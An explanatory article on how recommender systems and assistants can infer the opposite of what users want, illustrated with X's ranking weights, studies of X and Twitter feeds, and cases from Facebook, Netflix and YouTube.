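# When recommenders and assistants infer the opposite of what users want

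## How systems infer preferences from behaviour, and what counts as an inversion

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, songs or products to show a person. Search engines do much the same for web pages, and AI assistants choose one answer from the many they could give. All of them need some idea of what the person wants. Few people would fill in a questionnaire before every video, so these systems rely mostly on behaviour, such as what people click, how long they watch, which posts they hide and how they rate an answer. A recorded action used this way is a behavioural signal, and what the system concludes the person wants is an inferred preference.

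An inversion occurs when a signal moves the system's estimate of a user's preferences, or what the system serves, in the opposite direction to what the user wants. For example, Facebook's ranking treated hiding a post as a strong sign of dislike until the company noticed in 2015 that some people hid almost every post in their feed, including posts they had liked.

### From one action to the next

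The social network X, formerly Twitter, has released much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The notes to the code (X, 2026) describe a loop that begins with the user's engagement history, a record of likes, replies and shares. When the user opens the app, the system fetches this history and gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others found by a similarity search of everyone else's posts. It removes duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a neural network uses the history to estimate how likely the user is to take various actions, including liking, replying, reposting and clicking, but also muting the author or pressing "not interested". Another component combines these estimates into a single score, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk-through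 of the code, the system narrows a few thousand candidates to 35 posts.

The score is a weighted sum over all the actions on the list:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

X's system multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) describes this as the typical design and cites leaked TikTok documents with a formula of the same form for likes, comments, plays and viewing time. Employees generally choose the weights based on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the product.

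*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights in X's code as of August: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying the post's link. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick) gives a weight of −43.2 for "not interested" in the same month. The table applies some of these weights to two posts and one user, with invented probabilities.

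| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.400 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2% | −0.086 | 0.4% | −0.173 |
| Score | | | 0.084 | | 0.277 |

Post B scores more than three times as high, almost entirely because of the reply term, although this user is ten times less likely to like it and twice as likely to dismiss it. The user might reply because the post asks about something they know well, or because they feel compelled to object to it. The formula doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

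The weights multiply predictions, not counts, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out. They also correct for frequency, because few people copy links and a tiny probability needs a large multiplier to affect the score at all. A weight of 20 therefore does not mean that copying a link shows forty times as much liking as a like does. The sign of a weight is easier to interpret, since posts that attract an action move up the feed if its weight is positive and down if it is negative.

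Ranking post B first makes the user more likely to see it and so more likely to reply. The reply joins the history and raises the next estimate for posts like B. This can happen even if the network predicts replies perfectly. The assumption that people reply to things they want comes from the positive weight somebody chose to put on replies. An assumption about how wants lead to actions is a user model, and often nobody has written it down. The log is a poor check on it because users can only react to what the ranking shows them. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) makes the related point about Twitter that when an algorithm has optimized for clicks, users may click more for reasons unrelated to valuing the items more.

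Search engines run a similar loop on clicks and repeated queries. Chat assistants often learn from ratings. People rate answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict those ratings, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Implicit and explicit signals

Systems infer preferences from explicit and implicit signals. Explicit signals come through controls meant for feedback, such as ratings and "hide" or "not interested" buttons. Implicit signals come from other behaviour, such as clicks, repeated queries and time spent on a post. A user who spends forty seconds on a post, for example, may only be trying to work out what it is about. Replies are also implicit signals, since people address them to the author of the post and not to the ranking system.

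Implicit signals are appealing mainly because they are plentiful. According to Milli and colleagues, Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it because it had much more viewing data. YouTube instead gave likes and dislikes more weight relative to views, to try to curb clickbait titles. X uses both kinds of signal. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with 100% probability.

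Explicit signals usually provide more information per action than implicit ones. People click on good and bad items alike, but mostly reserve their likes for the good ones. In the Twitter project, Milli, Belli and Hardt started from one explicit control, "See less often", and assumed that users did not value the tweets they used it on. They then used a model to infer what other actions implied, and it ranked a retweet as better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as better than a click. That ranking depends on the initial assumption. If users press a button for reasons its designers did not foresee, a system that treats the button as its most reliable signal will make its most confident mistakes when interpreting those presses.

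### When a signal is evidence of wanting

Milli and colleagues treat value as a hidden variable, V, equal to 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. They argue that a recommender should estimate the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did. They require that the probability of their starting signal differ between the two cases, because an action that is equally likely whether or not the user values the item carries no information about V.

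The direction of the difference matters as much as its existence. A signal *s* is evidence of wanting only if

P(*s* | wanted) > P(*s* | not wanted)

where the bar means "given that the item is". This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. After the signal, the odds that the person wants the item equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio P(*s* | wanted) / P(*s* | not wanted). A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A system that has the ratio on the wrong side of 1 learns backwards.

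Suppose, with invented numbers, that a podcast app records when a listener skips back thirty seconds. The designers think people skip back to hear a good passage again, so they assume a 30% chance of a skip back in an episode the listener wants more of and a 10% chance in one she does not. But this listener skips back when she cannot make out what the hosts are saying, and for her the two figures are reversed. The app starts with a 50% estimate that she wants a new show. After she skips back once, the estimate rises to 75%, when it should have fallen to 25%. After she does the same in the next episode, it reaches 90% when it should be 10%, so the extra data has only strengthened the wrong conclusion.

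An action is evidence that a user wants an item only if she takes it at a higher rate with items she wants than with items she doesn't. If someone finishes 60% of the videos she wants more of and 80% of the ones she would rather not see again, finishing a video is evidence that she doesn't want more of it, even though she finishes most of the videos she wants.

Milli and colleagues define value-faithfulness as how much more likely a user is to take an action on the more valuable of two items than on the less valuable one. They assume it is positive because a designer who finds otherwise can use the opposite behaviour instead, such as not clicking. This assumption is mathematically harmless, but in practice the designer has to know the sign, which may differ from one user to the next. X gives a reply the same basic weight whether the user replies to friends or replies mainly to argue with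 strangers.

### Errors that are not inversions

When a user accidentally likes a post she meant to scroll past, the system's estimate of her preferences moves the wrong way. This is random error, because such slips happen on wanted and unwanted posts alike, and their effect fades as data builds up. In the model of Milli, Pierson and Garg, the best weight for an action is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the system's predictions of it. Variance is always positive, so noise shrinks the best weight but never changes its sign. An inversion requires the opposite sign, and a smaller weight only makes an inversion milder.

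A system can mistake people's errors for their preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) observe that methods for inferring preferences usually assume people choose what is best for them, apart from some random error. Real errors are more regular, because people hold lasting false beliefs and repeatedly give in to the same temptations. A model that treats these errors as random may infer that a person does not want what they repeatedly fail to choose.

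Ignoring a signal is a different failure from inverting it. X's code contains a yes-or-no prediction of whether the user will linger on a post, and by the developer's reading, its weight is zero. If someone presses a button to see less of a topic and the feed doesn't change, the system has failed to act on the request, but it has not inferred the opposite of what the person wants.

Conflicting wants are harder to separate. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict that person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value. In a simulated case, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers a taste for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model allows for temptation, in which someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but would prefer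 $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. It gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. That is only slightly better than chance, as expected from three meals, but it shows that a reasonable model can infer the opposite preference from the same choices.

A feed that serves this agent more doughnuts inverts its preference only if the agent really wants the café, and its choices don't show that, because it has chosen both. Milli, Pierson and Garg settle such questions by defining an item's value as how the user would judge it on reflection. A system that moves against that judgement can count as inverting the user's preference if there is good evidence of what the judgement would be. Without that evidence, the person simply has two wants, and the system has served one of them.

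Users who are not ambivalent may behave in a similar way to steer their recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spotify user who ignores a "guilty pleasure" song for fear of getting too many like it. The user enjoys the song, so the system is wrong if it infers dislike, but its recommendations may still be what the user hoped for. The definition covers both the system's estimate and what it serves, and one can be wrong when the other is not, so it is worth checking which one a given case concerns.

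### Three tests for a documented case

To show that an inversion happened, an account has to establish:

1. what the user wanted, from some source other than the signal itself;
2. that the system used the signal;
3. that the system's estimate, or what it served, then moved away from what the user wanted.

Without independent evidence of what users want, the argument is circular. When Milli, Pierson and Garg compared weighting schemes on about 70 million links from Facebook, they used the "love" reaction as a proxy for value and scored the other reactions by their correlation with it. That is workable for comparing weights, but it uses one behaviour to judge the rest. Users' stated preferences, meaning what they say when asked, are better evidence here, as are their private accounts of why they pressed the button.

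It is hard to establish which signals a platform uses, because companies log far more than they rank on. Published code helps, though it dates quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted that platforms adjust their weights often. By early December 2026, X's had moved to 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Published code can also be incomplete. Mick found that X now labels posts that fish for replies, and that X says predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of those posts. He could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

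The last test requires comparing what the system served with what it would have served without the signal. If someone asks for less football and sees more of it the following week, the cause may be the start of a World Cup rather than the request.

A controlled experiment is the best evidence, because random assignment supplies that comparison. Cen and colleagues had 750 people use a music player and told them different things about how its algorithm learned. Those who heard that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who heard that it learned from listening time. This is strong evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change the signals people send, but the experiment did not test whether a recommender then moved away from what people wanted.

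The next strongest evidence is an operator's admission that its system made this mistake. The company can see which signals the system used and has little reason to invent a mistake, though it chooses what to disclose and may leave out the numbers. Surveys that compare what people say they want with what they got are weaker. They are good evidence of what people wanted, but less good evidence of which signal caused the mismatch. A single user's report is the weakest evidence. That user knows better than anyone what they wanted, but sees only the feed, where a reversed signal and a coincidence look the same.

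## Anger and grief read as interest

People often respond most actively to posts they can't stand. They reply to object, share the post to show friends how bad it is, and read the whole thread to see whether it gets worse. In a feed that ranks posts by predicted replies, shares and viewing time, these responses help the post rank higher.

Suppose a nurse on X sees a post with a false claim about vaccines and writes a reply correcting it. X then predicts that she will reply to similar posts, and she probably would, to correct them too. But predicted replies raise a post's score, so each correction leads X to show her more false claims. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists a prediction in X's formula for the chance of a reply, but none for the reply's tone.

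Recommenders that use viewing time count a minute on a post in its favour, whether the user enjoys the post or is reading about a car crash and wishes she had never opened it.

Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote in September 2024 that its algorithm treats forwarding a post to friends as a strong sign of liking it, because forwarding takes effort, and that X could not yet tell when someone had forwarded a post out of outrage. He gave no figures for how often this happens. The weights in X's August 2026 code still fit his reasoning about effort. Social Media Today lists about 5 points for sharing a post by direct message, ten times the value of a like. Effort is a reasonable measure of how strongly someone feels about a post, but it doesn't show whether the feeling is good or bad.

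### The 2026 study of values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether X's ranking works against what users care about. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow, and their ranked "For You" feed. Participants also reported their own values on a scale developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which covers 19 values, including caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human ratings then scored how strongly each post expressed each value.

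Among posts from followed accounts, those about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition were more likely to reach "For You", while those about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature were less likely to. In the study's regression, the coefficient was 0.133 for the group of values that Schwartz calls conservation and −0.054 for the group that covers concern for other people and for nature.

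The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the values the feed amplified with the values people said they held. It equals 1 if the feed amplifies values in the same order as the person ranks them, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. For amplification, the average was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). The amplification average was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans.

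In a preregistered replication, the figure was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The result for Democrats replicated well. The sign for Republicans changed between the two studies, so it is safest to treat the ranking as roughly neutral towards their values. Participants noticed some of the party difference, but both groups thought the algorithm was closer to their values than it was.

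These correlations are weak, and they describe how the ranking selects posts rather than the finished feed. The ranking picks from a pool that already leans towards the user's values, so a negative correlation means that the ranking works against that lean, not that most of the posts people saw offended them.

The amplification estimates appear to come from one regression over all users, and the researchers then compared them with each person's values. If X boosted posts about tradition for everybody, people who care more about nature than about tradition would get a negative correlation even if none of them had ever replied to anything. The main result therefore shows a mismatch between the ranking and users' values, but it doesn't show that X took a particular signal to mean the opposite of what it meant.

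### Likes, reposts and replies

To find the source of the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. The table shows how closely the values associated with each action matched the participants' own.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

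In the study, likes and reposts fit users' values in both parties and were far more common than replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the study found that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but these results don't support that.

*Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' own popular article in Fast Company Middle East, correctly places the clash in replies. But it also claims that users comment more often on content they disagree with than on content they agree with. In the paper, this holds on average only for Democrats, and only barely, since their correlation is −0.070, while the correlation for Republicans is slightly positive. The paper does support the claim that replies fit people's values much less well than likes and reposts do.

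The evidence on replies is also thin. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies.

Even so, a rare action can dominate a ranking if its weight is large enough. In code that X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. As a rough example, suppose 6.8% of a user's actions are replies worth 27 points each and the rest are likes worth 1. Replies then supply about two thirds of the points. At the August 2026 weights, where a reply is worth ten likes, they would supply about 42%. Outsiders don't know which weights applied when the study ran in autumn 2024, because X had not kept the 2023 code up to date despite Musk's promises of regular updates, according to Social Media Today.

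Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats see many posts that clash with their values, reply to some of them and then get more. They say their findings are consistent with this loop but that future work must test it causally. Their data also fit a simpler explanation. Across the platform, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranking that favours popular posts would therefore serve Democrats worse, even if the system correctly interpreted their replies. Epstein similarly told a reporter for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that there may be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

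### Asking people about the posts themselves

Values are an imperfect proxy for what people want. Someone who values protecting nature more than public safety may still want to read about burglaries on her street. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, avoided this problem by asking Twitter users about individual tweets.

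The researchers recruited 806 users through a crowd-working site in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and covered the screen so participants couldn't read them in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They reported what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like this one. If a tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about their own side and the other side.

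Whether users want these tweets matters because comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one can't settle the issue alone. If the ranked feed contains angrier tweets than the people someone follows usually post, the algorithm might be exploiting a weakness, or it might be correctly predicting that the user prefers those people's angry tweets.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), and made readers angrier by 0.27. They also made readers slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because they reasoned that platforms keep the versions of a feed that bring users back. Among political tweets, the increase in anger was larger, at 0.75 for the anger expressed and 0.37 for the anger readers felt. The ranked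 tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and a little better about their own side, by 0.08.

Overall, people wanted the tweets ranked by Twitter slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But on politics, where the ranking had selected strongly for anger, they wanted the ranked tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

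The audit provides good evidence about what people wanted, because that evidence doesn't depend on the signals the ranking used. But the audit compared Twitter's whole formula with date order, so it shows less clearly which signal brought in the unwanted tweets. The formula at the time combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, and any of them could have been responsible.

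The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, with 56% Democrats compared with 43% in a national election survey. And participants had to consider every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by participants' own answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, although the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side.

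### What X has said and changed

On 18 August 2026, responding to the study of values, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger to attract a response). He added that X had been "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content." His account is better evidence of an inversion than the study's correlations because he had access to X's data and was describing cause and effect. X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

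X had already started to change the ranking by then. In June, Musk called for a complete overhaul, and Bier said X should show posts that preserve long-term relationships between users instead of optimizing only for consumption (Roboin, *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm*, 2026). On 13 July, Bier announced a "small tweak" to make people's posts more visible to their mutuals, the accounts they follow that also follow them back. He said the algorithm had been missing data about mutuals, and that this had made replies feel like a battleground with strangers (Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026).

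Bier later described the tweak as a 15-fold boost to the reply predictor for friends' posts. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the August code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. The bonus applies only to original posts by mutuals.

An example with invented probabilities shows how the change helps. A user has a 3% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo and an 8% chance of replying to a stranger's ragebait. X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. Before the change, predicted replies added 0.30 points to the ragebait's score and 0.15 to the photo's. After the change, they still add 0.30 to the ragebait's score but add 0.60 to the photo's, so the photo ranks higher if the other terms are equal.

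The change pushes ragebait down the feed, but X still counts an angry reply as interest, so a furious answer to a stranger raises the score of the next post like it. If someone keeps arguing about politics with a brother-in-law and they follow each other, X now gives the next argument four times as much weight.

Bier said that the change had reduced ragebait roughly tenfold, but gave no data. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that its writer had seen no such improvement. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, one user found that the share of the first 300 posts from accounts they followed had risen from 27% to 37%. That fits a shift towards familiar people, but it covers a single account and doesn't measure anger.

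In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, which address part of this. By Mick's reading of the code, X now looks up these labels for the top 200 posts it could show a user. If X has switched on the rule that denies labeled posts points for replies, the rule would deal with deliberate bait, but a sincere post that enrages its readers would keep its points.

X has also replaced much of its ranking system since the study of values collected its data. X says the current version runs on a model derived from Grok, the company's chatbot. The study's figures describe the feed of autumn 2024, and nobody has published a comparable measurement of the new one.

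### Facebook's "angry" reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the "like" button, including "love", "sad" and "angry". These showed a user's feeling more clearly than a reply did, but for three years Facebook's ranking counted even "sad" and "angry" in a post's favour. Internal documents that the Washington Post described in October 2021 show that from 2017 the ranking treated each emoji reaction as worth five likes, on the theory that posts with many reactions kept people engaged.

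Some employees suspected early on that this would favour abusive posts and clickbait. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. The company had already lowered the weight of an "angry" reaction to four likes in 2018. In September 2020 it cut that weight to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each.

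Facebook had counted anger as a sign of what would keep people engaged. According to the same documents, when it stopped, people saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were still as active on Facebook as before.

But these findings concern the quality of what people saw, not whether they wanted it. Someone who presses "angry" on a report about a landlord evicting a family is probably angry at the landlord and may want more such reporting. Someone else may press it because a post is a lie, and want fewer posts like it. Counting the reaction as five likes suits the first reader but treats the second reader's objection as a request for more. Facebook's old weight must have inverted some people's preferences in this way, but the documents don't show how many. A weight of zero ends the inversion by ignoring both reactions, but it gives the second reader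 no way to ask for less.

### The argument that behaviour shows what people want

The usual defence of engagement ranking is that people's choices show what they want better than their survey answers do. Economists call preferences inferred from choices revealed preferences, and often trust them more than stated ones. People give up nothing by answering a survey. Their answers may not predict what they will do, and may reflect what they think the researcher hopes to hear. On this view, a man who says he wants less political fighting but spends every evening taking part in it may like it.

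Some evidence supports treating engagement as a sign of interest. Milli and colleagues report in their audit that, in Twitter's own randomized experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), Nature Asia's summary of an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, reports that X's algorithmic feed also raised engagement. Some people enjoy an argument or follow their opponents in order to answer them, so not every angry reply is a request to see less of that content.

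But the defence works only if people choose consistently. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan dropped that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Their model splits the user into two decision-makers, with labels from psychology. System 1 acts on impulse and can keep the user scrolling. System 2 considers whether the time is well spent and decides whether to open the app at all. The platform can measure how long the user stayed, but not which system kept her there.

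In a simplified example with invented numbers, each of the first ten posts in a session gives System 2 one point, and each later post takes away half a point because it wastes time. System 2 would stop after ten. But after the tenth post and each later one, System 1 continues with probability *p*, which adds *p* / (1 − *p*) posts on average.

| Pull of the next post (*p*) | Average posts per session | Value of the session to System 2 |
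|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 0.5 |
| 0.96 | 34 | −2.0 |

If the platform keeps choosing more gripping posts, sessions grow from 11 posts to 29 while their value to the user falls almost to zero. On an engagement chart, this looks like steady progress. At 0.96, the average session leaves the user worse off, so the user, deciding with System 2, stops opening the app and engagement drops to zero.

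The full model produces the same pattern of rising engagement followed by sudden quitting. Whether more engagement means more value depends on the kinds of content the platform can choose from. The platform in the model tries to make users happy but fails because it can observe only what they do.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a similar split in people's reactions to real recommendations. It compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the articles that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, didn't feel better off, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A platform that measured only clicks and enjoyment would have picked the version people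 were less willing to return to.

These results explain why people regret their scrolling, but they don't show that regretted scrolling is an inversion. When System 1 wants a post and System 2 doesn't, a feed that shows the post satisfies one of the user's two conflicting preferences. The minute spent on the car crash is an example. The political tweets that people rejected in the audit may be another, because the participants answered on reflection, while the ranking had learned from what people do in the moment.

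The nurse who corrects vaccine claims is in a different position because she felt no pull towards the false claim. She wanted other readers to see the correction, and she did not want another post like it, either on impulse or on reflection. A feed that sends her more inverts her preference, as does one that treats a forwarded warning as approval. Musk's and Bier's statements are good evidence that X did this. How often it happened is unknown, because an argument that someone enjoys leaves the same record as one that she feels obliged to have.

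### "Year in Review"

In December 2014 Facebook was promoting "Year in Review", a feature that gathered a user's pictures from the past year into a cheerful album. Eric Meyer, an American web designer and writer, had avoided making one. His daughter Rebecca had died of brain cancer that June, on her sixth birthday. Facebook put a preview of an album in his feed anyway, with a photo of Rebecca surrounded by drawings of people dancing at a party and a caption saying that this was what his year had looked like.

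Facebook appears to have picked pictures largely by how many likes and comments they had. In 2014 "like" was the only reaction it offered, so friends who wanted to show sympathy without writing anything had to press the same button they used for wedding photos. Their condolences would have made the picture look like a highlight of the year. The defence that people's choices reveal what they want doesn't apply to Meyer, because the behaviour Facebook misread was mostly other people's, and he had chosen to leave the feature alone.

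The evidence is mainly one user's report, but there is little doubt about what Meyer wanted or what Facebook showed him, and the manager responsible for the feature apologised. It is unclear exactly how the software chose the photo.

Meyer called the episode "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty" in an essay he published that Christmas Eve. He didn't accuse anyone of malice, and pointed out that the feature worked well for the many people who had had a good year. He suggested that Facebook leave the picture out of the preview until it knew the user wanted to see it, and first ask people whether they would like to look back at their year at all.

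## Buttons that users understood differently from their designers

The friends who pressed "like" under Eric Meyer's photo had no other button. But people also find their own uses for buttons whose labels seem clear. A company that relies on the label can then misinterpret even users' deliberate signals.

### Facebook's "hide" button

On 31 July 2015, Facebook announced a small change to its News Feed. Users could hide any post from its menu, and the ranking treated a hide as a strong sign that they wanted fewer posts like it. According to the announcement, Tas and Wang's *A Better Understanding of "Hide"*, most people hid posts only occasionally, and for them this interpretation was usually right. But a small group hid a very large number of posts, and some of them hid almost everything in their feed, even posts they had already liked or commented on.

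The reason came out the following January, in Will Oremus's *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed* (2016), a Slate report from inside the News Feed team. Facebook's data scientists knew that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding. A smaller group within that 5%, the "superhiders", hid posts to mark them as read, much as people archive messages in Gmail. A superhider might enjoy her cousin's baby photo, leave a comment and then hide the photo to get it out of the way. Facebook would count the hide against similar posts.

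What a system should infer when a user hides a post depends on how often she hides wanted and unwanted posts. The table gives invented rates for three users. For each user, the system starts with a 50% estimate that she wants more posts like this one, and the last column shows what the estimate should be after she hides it.

| User | Hides wanted posts | Hides unwanted posts | Ratio | Estimate after a hide |
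|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides only what annoys her | 0.1% | 2% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Clears every post | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| Clears what she has read, skips what bores her | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |

Facebook in effect treated every user like the one in the first row. For the second user, a hide gives no information about her preferences, so the estimate should not have changed. For the third, a hide is weak evidence that she liked the post. The posts she leaves alone are more informative. She leaves alone 5% of the posts she wants and 20% of those she doesn't, so when she leaves one alone, the estimated chance that she wants it should fall to 20%.

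If Facebook penalised everything a superhider hid, the penalties would have fallen most heavily on the friends and Pages she saw most often. Consistent with this, the change led superhiders to see more posts from the friends and Pages they were connected to, according to Tas and Wang.

Facebook made "hide" count less for superhiders, but it still counted against a post. For the second and third users in the table, a smaller penalty still moves the estimate in the wrong direction, only more slowly. Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed* overstates the change when it says that hiding a story no longer meant that superhiders didn't want to see it.

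Facebook also expected total hides to rise, because superhiders would see more posts and hide those too. It warned Page owners that they might see this in their statistics. A team that used hides to measure annoyance would have concluded that the feed had got worse.

This is one of the better-documented inversions, because Facebook admitted the mistake and could see likes and comments on the same posts that people had hidden. But it didn't publish the number of superhiders, and said only that these users "may" want to see similar posts. Oremus says the company tests such changes first in a simulation, then on employees and then on a small fraction of users, while tracking engagement, time on the site, advertising revenue and loading times. Those figures can show whether superhiders used Facebook more after the change, but not whether they preferred their new feed.

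### Stars and thumbs at Netflix

Until April 2017, Netflix showed one to five stars beside each title and let subscribers give their own ratings. The stars shown predicted how much the individual subscriber would like the title, but many people took them for an average of everyone's ratings, as on a shopping site. One blogger (Elezea, 2009) took a few weeks to notice that the stars in search results were Netflix's "best guess", and then hovered over them every time to find the real average. Eight years later, Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* acknowledged that many members were still confused about what the stars did.

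Netflix wanted to know whether people had enjoyed a film, but people who think they are contributing to a public average have a reason to rate it on its merits. Quartz's *Netflix doesn't care whether you think the film is good* reported that some subscribers gave higher ratings to the kind of thing they aspired to watch than to what they watched, and that this led to bad recommendations.

According to Variety, Todd Yellin, then Netflix's vice-president of product, told reporters that users gave documentaries five stars and silly movies three, but watched the silly movies more often. Tubefilter (2017) quoted a version in which Yellin imagined someone who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, but watches the Sandler film ten times more often. The "ten times" was part of a rhetorical question, and Netflix doesn't seem to have published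 a measured figure.

Some subscribers used the stars as notes to themselves. One reader who commented on Variety's report gave two stars to films not worth renting again, four to films that were, and five to those worth saving for a day ill in bed. Like the superhiders, this reader had a private code, but it did little harm because the reader still gave more stars to films they liked more. A private meaning causes an inversion only when it is the opposite of what the designer intended.

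Netflix replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, and its displayed predictions with a percentage match. In a 2016 test on hundreds of thousands of members, the thumbs had drawn three times as many ratings as the stars. Cameron Johnson, Netflix's director of product innovation, told Quartz that the thumbs also agreed better with what people went on to play.

Netflix attributed the threefold increase in ratings to people understanding that thumbs teach the system their tastes. That is plausible, but choosing between two options is also quicker than choosing among five, and the test changed both the symbols and the number of options. More feedback was valuable to Netflix either way, and Liedtke (2017), in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away*, attributed the switch to the company's dissatisfaction with how much it was getting. The increase doesn't show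 that each rating was a better guide to what the person wanted.

The closer fit with viewing is better evidence, but only if viewing shows what people want. Another of Variety's readers objected to this assumption, explaining that they played "fluff" on repeat in the background but watched something good only once, with full attention. Netflix's case for the change therefore has the same problem as engagement ranking. Someone who gives five stars to the Ukraine documentary may sincerely want more documentaries, though not after a long day at work. Subscribers clearly misunderstood the stars, but it is less clear how often this moved Netflix's recommendations away from what they wanted.

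Thumbs had a drawback too, because they couldn't distinguish films people liked from films they loved. Netflix added a double thumbs-up in 2022 to make that distinction, as *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* explains. The company had also decided to keep using the old star ratings, of which it had once counted more than 10 billion. If a subscriber had spent years rating films like a critic, those ratings would still be in the system.

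### "Dislike" on YouTube Shorts

In June 2026 YouTube began removing the dislike button from Shorts, its short vertical videos, because users had shown that a dislike could mean anything from "poor audio quality" to "not my cup of tea." It kept "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel." Longer videos still have the dislike button.

YouTube first tried merging its "Dislike" and "Not interested" controls. Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* described a test in December 2025 in which some viewers saw a single thumbs-down labelled "Dislike" and others saw it labelled "Not interested". The button did the same thing under either label. YouTube said many people already used the two options interchangeably or weren't sure how they differed. Rene Ritchie, who represents YouTube to video makers, later said the overlap had also created "ambiguity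 for our recommendation systems", according to PPC Land (2026).

Both of YouTube's examples are complaints, so the system correctly infers that the user disliked the video, but it can still wrongly infer that they dislike the subject. Suppose a woodworker dislikes a video about dovetail joints because a drill drowns out the speaker. If YouTube responds by showing her fewer woodworking videos, it has inferred the opposite of what she wants. YouTube hasn't said how often this happened.

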